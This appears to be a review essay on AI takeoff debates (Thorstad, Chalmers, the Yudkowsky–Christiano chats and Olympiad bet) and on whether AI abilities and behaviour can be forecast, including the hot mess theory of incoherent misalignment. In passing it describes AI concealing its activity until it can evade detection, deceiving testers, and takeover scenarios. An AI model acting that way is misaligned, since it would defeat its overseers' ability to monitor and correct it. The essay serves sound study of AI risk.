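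Hendrik Luuk makes a newer version of the argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He simulated agents that choose hypotheses to test. More intelligent agents choose better but cannot make a test run faster. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical domain, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where tests ran a hundred times faster. The result mostly follows from assuming that intelligence cannot shorten a test, for example by finding a quicker experiment. Luuk also concedes that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

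**Physical limits.** Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they carry too much energy, and new chip factories cost billions. He comes close to the fallacy that Yudkowsky found in Chollet, because the existence of a limit doesn't show that it is near. Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits and thought human brains were unlikely to be near them. Limits on transistors also leave room for better algorithms. Thorstad raises only the possibility that algorithms are close to the best achievable too.

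**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

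The same chess and Go results can support either side, depending on the scale. Ratings in both games use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to offer a measure that grows exponentially, and says none has been plausible so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since provided a candidate. It found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every seven months.

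Thorstad also makes a second, harder demand, that defenders show that whatever is growing exponentially makes AI proportionately better at designing AI. Chalmers's premise requires this, and neither Elo ratings nor task lengths show it.

### Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's strongest criticism is of Chalmers's defence of proportionality, which uses Turing as an example. Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. Chalmers also moves from intelligence to design ability without justifying the step. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. The premise may still be true, but this example does very little to support it.

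The other target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that each further unit of intelligence becomes easier to add as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity doubled every eighteen months on roughly constant effort.

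Thorstad objects that the effort rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant. He is right, but this matters less than he suggests. Over the same period, each doubling came to add far more hardware capacity than the early ones had, so the effort per added unit still fell enormously. On Bostrom's model, hardware capacity would still grow faster than exponentially. The objection therefore has to rest on Thorstad's other point, that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence.

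### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's first reason for skepticism is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He concludes that people should give the singularity hypothesis little credence until its defenders provide many excellent reasons to believe it.

If the prior is low because ideas get harder to find and growth hits bottlenecks, then Thorstad is counting those arguments twice. He could appeal instead to the many curves that rose steeply and then flattened, like world population. They are a fair reason to doubt any curve that runs to infinity, but a weaker reason to doubt a large acceleration, since the growth rate of the world economy has jumped before, as Hanson stressed.

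Chalmers asked opponents to say where the argument fails and proponents to show that no obstacle stops it. Sharing the burden this way seems fairer, because Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and someone who grants that also needs to explain why huge numbers of artificial researchers would not speed up research very much.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence as mixed but finds some indication that the returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. This counts against a low prior. It is not the extraordinary evidence Thorstad asks for, but it makes it hard to justify being nearly certain that he is right.

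Even if defenders fail to meet the burden, that shows only that their claim lacks support. Thorstad goes further when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He is more careful in the published abstract, where he calls the growth assumptions "undersupported". That word fits his arguments better than "implausible", which he used in the working-paper version (Thorstad 2022).

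### What the replies defend

The strongest replies concede some points to the skeptics. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time and in ways that matter for safety.

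Thorstad had partly anticipated this move. He argued that anyone who predicts catastrophe without a singularity has a harder case to make. They must explain how one AI would come to dominate when rivals and governments have time to react, how an AI without near-magical powers could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors.

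The last of these is much less convincing now, because AI systems already do part of the research that builds their successors. The other two still hold. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would leave much less time to react, but it would not by itself give any system the means to overpower everyone else.

### One essay, one rebuttal

Before Yudkowsky replied, Chollet complained on Twitter that his critics offered only "braindead arguments and insults". Yudkowsky said that Chollet deserved better, and quoted so much of the essay that readers can check almost every answer against the passage it addresses. Because they argued in writing, neither man had to shorten his case to fit a time limit, but Yudkowsky could also put off the question of why science has slowed, or answer it with what he called a "Fits-on-a-T-Shirt" rejoinder, without having to return to it.

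A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, and he answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about seven outright skeptics, only three of whom discussed his arguments in detail. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions set a minimum size for each improvement. That answers the objection as stated, but someone still has to show that machines would keep achieving that minimum.

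An anonymous peer reviewer pressed Thorstad to discuss scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, and he added a long footnote about them.

The most productive exchange was in the comments on a forum post about *Rebooting the singularity*. A commenter objected that running twice as many AI researchers is not like hiring twice as many people, because the copies are identical. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher. The copies could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that kept hiring would have to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The commenter then named the assumption behind the disagreement, which was that AI will at some point stop behaving like today's language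 models and start behaving like a "little guy in the computer".

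## Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, 2021: searching for a bet

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who, unlike Chollet and Thorstad, shared much of his concern that AI could cause a catastrophe. But they doubted that he could know as much as he claimed about how it would happen.

They argued by text on a chat server that MIRI had set up, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated the conversations with Ngo. MIRI began publishing the logs on 15 November 2021. According to the preface to the first log, a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the logs are a complete record of several channels, with little editing beyond fixes to typos and confusing sentences.

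If takeoff were sudden, methods for controlling AI would have to be ready in advance, because there would be no time to test them on weaker systems. The dispute was over how likely a fast takeoff was, since Christiano himself put the chance at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

### Christiano's test

Christiano had proposed a test in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano gave the current rate as 3 to 4%.

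He expected this because a system that does something extremely well usually comes after one that does it slightly worse, and people would already be using the worse one. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else would have profited by spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed the world.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to only a year, so his slow takeoff could end very fast. It counts as slow because of the period before that, when AI is helping researchers noticeably but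 has not yet overtaken them.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no such four-year doubling would happen. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system nearly always exists, but denied that its effects are only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Similarly, he argued, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything.

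Yudkowsky also pointed out that a chain reaction behaves very differently when its multiplication factor, k, is 0.999 than when it is 1.001. In the toy model from his 2013 report, a first improvement leads to a total of 1,000 improvements at k = 0.999 and to an unlimited number at k = 1.001. But the total is only 10 at k = 0.9, so observers would have plenty of warning if k rose slowly. The example therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if k rises quickly, which is the point in dispute.

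Yudkowsky's main historical example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way there. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. He argued that companies, by contrast, will be trying to make AI useful at every stage and should pick up such gains early. Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, added that chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulates knowledge, while AI systems learn from human culture from the start. Yudkowsky answered that a small change in design had still produced very general intelligence. His answer shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers would find one late and all at once.

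Yudkowsky also thought much of the progress would not show up in economic statistics. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy. He expected regulation to also hold back driverless cars and houses built by AI, until some AI was powerful enough to ignore the regulators. Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse better factories, robots and solar panels.

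Yudkowsky looks right on this point so far. By late 2026, world output was still growing at roughly its old rate, despite AI's advances in mathematics and programming. But people have also had years to watch AI improve, as Christiano's view implies. His test measures economic output, so people could have a long warning even if output growth didn't meet the test.

### Go and the crowded road

The best evidence for sudden jumps within AI came from the game of Go. In a follow-up chat, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors had exceeded the earlier trend. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, so about five years had brought sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After adjusting for extra hardware and other factors,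 he first estimated that the system was about five years ahead of schedule, then revised this to about ten after rechecking his figures.

Christiano attributed the jump to how little money and effort had gone into Go programs before DeepMind arrived. He expected investors to pour huge sums into any technology close to human-level AI, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. Yudkowsky thought inventions often come from places where few people are looking. The Wright brothers, for example, had little competition even though the world spent a great deal on transport. He could imagine someone spending a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

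*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, an earlier post, asks whether the main gains will come from existing systems getting better or from new ones that improve faster. This disagreement is clearer than the one about "smooth" progress. Since 2021 the leading companies have followed similar approaches at enormous expense, which supports Christiano's view but doesn't rule out a cheaper, undiscovered approach.

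### Ngo's objection

In his second published conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo questioned how Yudkowsky reached his conclusions. He said that Yudkowsky's early work had relied too heavily on one "very powerful abstraction", the idea of optimisation applied to itself. He argued that even good abstractions become messy when applied to the real world, and that deep learning had produced powerful AI without any system rewriting its own code.

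Yudkowsky replied that messiness is no help in making predictions unless someone can say how it changes the outcome. He described his mistake differently: he had concentrated on the strongest answer to Hanson and missed a more boring one, that developers could use 10,000 chips and get results. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. Its theory about serving users wasn't wrong, but the company never got far enough to need it. He said he had always meant self-improvement as a way for AI to go far beyond the human level, not as the way to reach it.

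Ngo pointed out that the forecast had also rested on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make the argument irrelevant. With that assumption included, the argument was incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that he had learned to say such things out loud. Ngo's point is the stronger one, because people reading the 2008 debate wanted to know what would happen.

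Ngo suspected the same weakness in Yudkowsky's newer arguments, which relied on consequentialism, the idea that a capable system chooses actions for the outcomes it predicts. He asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory, which underlies this idea. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions look like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others. He said that nobody is impressed either when evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex.

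Ngo replied that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky thought there was too little to test, since natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation. In a later log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he complained that Ngo was treating probability theory like Newtonian gravity, which had helped astronomers predict the existence of Neptune. His objection is a fair defence of expected utility theory, but it doesn't justify his forecast of catastrophe, which nobody can derive from probability theory alone. Yudkowsky also needed assumptions about what training does to an AI, and those should be testable.

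### What could they bet on?

Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had caught people with views like Christiano's "flat-footed." This annoyed Christiano. He thought that anyone who claimed credit for such surprises should predict what would happen next, and he offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet. Both expected most trends to continue until shortly before the end of the world, though Christiano expected the trends themselves to become extreme. They disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe, and considered betting on it, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win that bet until a catastrophe happened.

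Income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, looked more promising for a bet. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach some level under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two, a range so wide that it was hard to draw a single prediction from it.

Christiano proposed making many small bets. Suppose he gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by about two to one. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by roughly one and a half to one. Christiano and Yudkowsky never assembled a set of eight such bets.

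Some of their remarks can now be checked. Five annual doublings from $10 million would give $320 million, but AI coding tools were earning billions by 2026. Christiano also predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, but it became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected AI to kill everyone before driverless cars were commercialized, but companies now sell rides in driverless taxis.

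### The Olympiad bet

They finally found a disagreement in the comments under the published chat. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI mastered the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, then put the chance of it happening by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. In the contest, school students attempt six very hard problems over two days, and a gold medal usually takes five correct solutions. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano raised his 2025 estimate to 8%, partly because four solutions are sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky saw that the forecasting site Metaculus also had about 8%, and said his own figure was at least 16%.

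*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet for reputation. If an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given this twice the probability that Christiano had. If not, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

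In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score under the same rules as human contestants, with no tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google also reached gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. His 4% forecast held up better, because neither company's system solved the sixth problem.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff would be fast and about 6% otherwise. He therefore saw some connection, but both numbers are low, and an event unlikely on either view is weak evidence for choosing between them.

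He also listed reasons why the result would show little. He had never worked on automated theorem proving. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so a sudden jump in it would not contradict his claim about crowded fields. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%, whatever they believed about takeoff. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% in 2022 did worse than either man.

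The way AI won also fits Christiano's general picture. OpenAI, a large company in a heavily funded race, used a general-purpose language model. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the better probability on the date, but the result did little to support either man's theory of takeoff.

### How much depends on self-improvement

Soares kept thinking about Ngo's criticism. In June 2022 he and Bensinger published *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a reply to people who thought MIRI's old interest in the subject showed poor judgment. They wrote that around 2008 many people thought human-level AI was impossible, or that it could never exceed humans by much. Recursive self-improvement was a direct argument that AI could far exceed humans.

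They thought an AI could cause a catastrophe without first improving itself. It might be too complicated to redesign itself and still invent a technology that kills everyone. But they also thought self-improvement might play an important early role, and expected a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and control. Showing that a rapid feedback loop won't happen would therefore rule out only one route to catastrophe, though it would also weaken the case for expecting very little warning.

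Soares and Bensinger conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 Soares had given it a 10 to 40% chance of leading to human-level AI. But they also said that AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, had vindicated the old argument. That claim is too strong, because success at games with simple, fixed rules is weak evidence about science or engineering.

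A reader objected that the post rewrote history, because the institute had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself, so the idea had been more than a debating point. The objection is good as history, but the argument about risk can hold without the original plan.

### What the chat logs gained and lost

The participants typed their discussion, so they could correct themselves as they went. When Ngo could not remember Yudkowsky advising people to prepare for a "miracle", he searched the transcript and found the passage within minutes. He had taken the word to mean an event too unlikely to plan for. Yudkowsky then put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at under 10%.

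The written record also made selective memory harder, because readers can see which evidence each man counted at the time. In another log, with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. In a later one, he and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, an AI reported to learn Atari games from very little play, and Yudkowsky thought it might falsify Christiano's view.

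But the format did little to keep the argument in order. Yudkowsky commented on *Takeoff Speeds* while reading it, and at one point admitted he had no idea where an argument was heading. He ended by saying he was too tired to argue calmly. Bensinger, in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, offered short summaries and audio versions, but one reader of the follow-up chat still called the series "long and difficult to read". Many people probably know the debate mainly through Alexander's essay of April 2022, which rearranged months of posts and chats as if they were one exchange. Alexander found the live chat "kind of disappointing", because the two men spent so much of it working out where they disagreed.

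Near the end of the second conversation, Ngo said that the format was reaching diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought someone just needed to do the thankless job of stopping every digression into abstractions. Ngo wasn't so sure, because the argument relied heavily on some of those abstractions.

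## Whether the abilities and behaviour of AI can be foreseen

The Olympiad bet was about when AI would gain one particular ability, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had a method for working out the date. Developers do have a method for forecasting a broader measure, how well a language model will predict text after training. Much of the dispute over predictability is about whether they can also use this method to forecast what the model will be able to do, and whether they can forecast its behaviour by any means.

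### Loss and abilities

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Over a huge range of sizes, loss has roughly followed a power law, L ∝ N^(−α), where N is the number of weights in the model and α is a small constant. If α is 0.1, a model ten times as large has about 21% less loss. Developers can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses on a logarithmic scale, and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model. This relationship has been one of the most reliable regularities in AI, although the line can bend, as it did in 2026 when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster.

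Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and hardly any of that text tests whether a model can, for example, find a flaw in a program. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accepted that larger models get better in predictable ways overall, but described abilities that did not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialized coding as examples. On a typical graph, models of several sizes do no better than random guessing, and the next larger ones do far better.

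This finding worried risk researchers because it seemed to undermine testing. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, then even if today's model fails to deceive its testers, that is little evidence that the next one will fail too.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by how researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the jumps appear under all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while scores improve smoothly under measures such as the probability of each correct word.

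Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If each generation of models halves the error rate per step, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. Someone who tests only whole tasks would see models go from almost always failing to usually succeeding in three generations, while tests of single steps would show steady progress throughout.

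### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in a score need not come from a sudden change in the model. This is a good answer to the claim that new abilities appear from nowhere, but a skill that grows smoothly can still have sudden consequences when only complete success matters. For example, a program with one broken part out of ten may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks emergent on a pass-or-fail test but smooth on a finer one. For safety, the label matters less than whether anyone was tracking the finer measure beforehand.

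Forecasting a jump in ability from per-step accuracy is harder than explaining the jump afterwards. A forecaster has to know which steps a task involves and precisely estimate the success rate on each. On a task with a hundred steps, 97% accuracy per step gives a success rate of about 5%, while 99% gives about 37%, so an error of two percentage points in the per-step estimate makes the forecast wrong by a factor of nearly eight.

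Some thresholds also remain whichever measure is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages stacked inside the network. Its author calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result does refute the claim that all emergence comes from the measure. But the task is artificial, and although the threshold is sudden, anyone who has worked out the minimum number of layers can predict which models will fail.

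Later work has made some predictions more precise without answering Wei and colleagues' question. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward success. In tests on eight models and seven training algorithms, a single direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the gains in reasoning, and the model moved along it at a nearly constant rate. The researchers could therefore extrapolate from the early part of a run and skip much of the rest, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But this method predicts where a run will end only after it has started, and developers deciding whether to train a model, or governments deciding whether to allow it, need a prediction before then.

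### How forecasters have scored

People can also forecast AI abilities by judgment, and there are now enough results to check their accuracy. The tournament whose superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields did equally well overall.

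The institute also runs LEAP, a panel that makes regular forecasts about AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined it in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the results were far outside what people expected:

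| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
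| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, more than a thousand of them answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

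These misses are not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have done the same, in which case one wrong guess about the trend would have thrown off their forecasts for mathematics, programming and task length. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curves, and came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The ten-step task behaves the same way while success is still rare.

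A different group, the respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025, did better over a shorter period. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way of tracking a view of the world in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The respondents probably follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only a year ahead, but their result counts against the idea that AI progress is too erratic for anyone to forecast.

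People who extended steep trends predicted the pace of progress better than people who expected those trends to flatten. This favours the risk researchers, but only on technical questions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split between technical and other predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves and then work as agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics and economics will now matter more for how AI goes, and that extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs doesn't help much in predicting them.

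AI models can now make forecasts themselves. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new models with people whose forecasts dated from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable every month. This objection is more about exactly how the models rank against superforecasters than about whether the models are improving.

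None of these scores measures skill at forecasting catastrophe. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risk. It hopes that questions that resolve in 2030 will help answer this.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky's Kasparov example is the usual argument that people can foresee who will win a contest with a superintelligent AI but not how. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play those moves and be just as strong, so a weaker player cannot predict all of them. But people can predict the likely result without knowing any of the moves, because a player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 99% of the available points.

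A chess player's rating can forecast the result of a game because the player has the same aim from the first move to the last. If a grandmaster picked a new aim every few moves, sometimes trying to win, sometimes to lose and sometimes to arrange the pawns in a pattern, the moves would be at least as hard to predict, but the rating would no longer forecast the result. Applying the chess argument to AI therefore assumes that an AI which departs from its developers' intentions will keep departing in the same direction.

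Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, thought the usual argument for AI catastrophe relied on an assumption people hadn't noticed. He set out the argument in four steps: machines become as intelligent as the smartest humans, then far more intelligent, then extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have, and if that goal is even slightly wrong, the result is a disaster. He argued that the third step requires an AI to be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in pursuing a goal than any person or institution has ever been. Humans are the smartest creatures we know of, yet they contradict themselves, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He hypothesised instead that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory.

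Whether AI systems are coherent also affects how much warning people would get. A coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference between its goal and the intended one started to matter. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if AI systems are instead incoherent, their incoherence should be obvious at every stage of their development.

### Ranking crows, companies and chatbots

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on fourteen acquaintances without telling them his hypothesis. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, sixty in all. Five people then ranked the sixty by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed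 set of goals.

Within each category, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent by the other group. But the raters agreed fairly well about intelligence and often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study and listed several ways it could mislead. People may understand a sea anemone's aims better than a crow's, and a clever plan looks confused to people who don't understand it.

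One of his caveats weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledged. He suggested that an entity's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it uses coherently. An AI could therefore become less coherent and more dangerous at the same time. For example, if capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from a half to a fifth, effective power still rises from 5 to 20.

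Critics emphasized this point. A reader commenting on the essay under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* restated it as a series of premises, the first being that one agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently. That premise is false, since people have driven to extinction many species that Sohl-Dickstein's raters would presumably have ranked as more coherent than us. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. That is a sensible question about danger in general, but the chess argument is that one can predict the outcome, which also depends on the direction of the influence.

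### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic and helped to turn the hypothesis into an experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same question many times and asked how much of their error repeated from run to run. They used the standard decomposition

Error = Bias² + Variance

where bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much single answers scatter around that average. Incoherence, which they also call error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction.

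Suppose the right answer is 10, and four models each answer twice:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| C | 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Model A might be aiming for 14, while model D seems incoherent. Model C is by far the most accurate, yet its errors are more incoherent than those of A or B. This is possible because incoherence describes the kind of error a model makes, not the amount.

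The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real programming problems from GitHub, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For programming, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, and for multiple choice, they used a version of the decomposition designed for probabilities.

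Their clearest finding is that, across all the tasks, errors were more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

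Model size had mixed effects on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

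Averaging several answers made errors more coherent, as the theory predicts, because averaging divides variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. Averaging four independent answers from model C would reduce its variance from 1 to 0.25 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an AI acting in the world often can't take an action several times and average the results.

### From errors to risk

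Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks would probably be inconsistent and would not serve any stable goal. They expected these failures to resemble industrial accidents more than a long campaign against human interests. In their summary for a general audience, they imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worried about developers training a model to pursue a badly chosen goal, and thought their results made that problem relatively more important.

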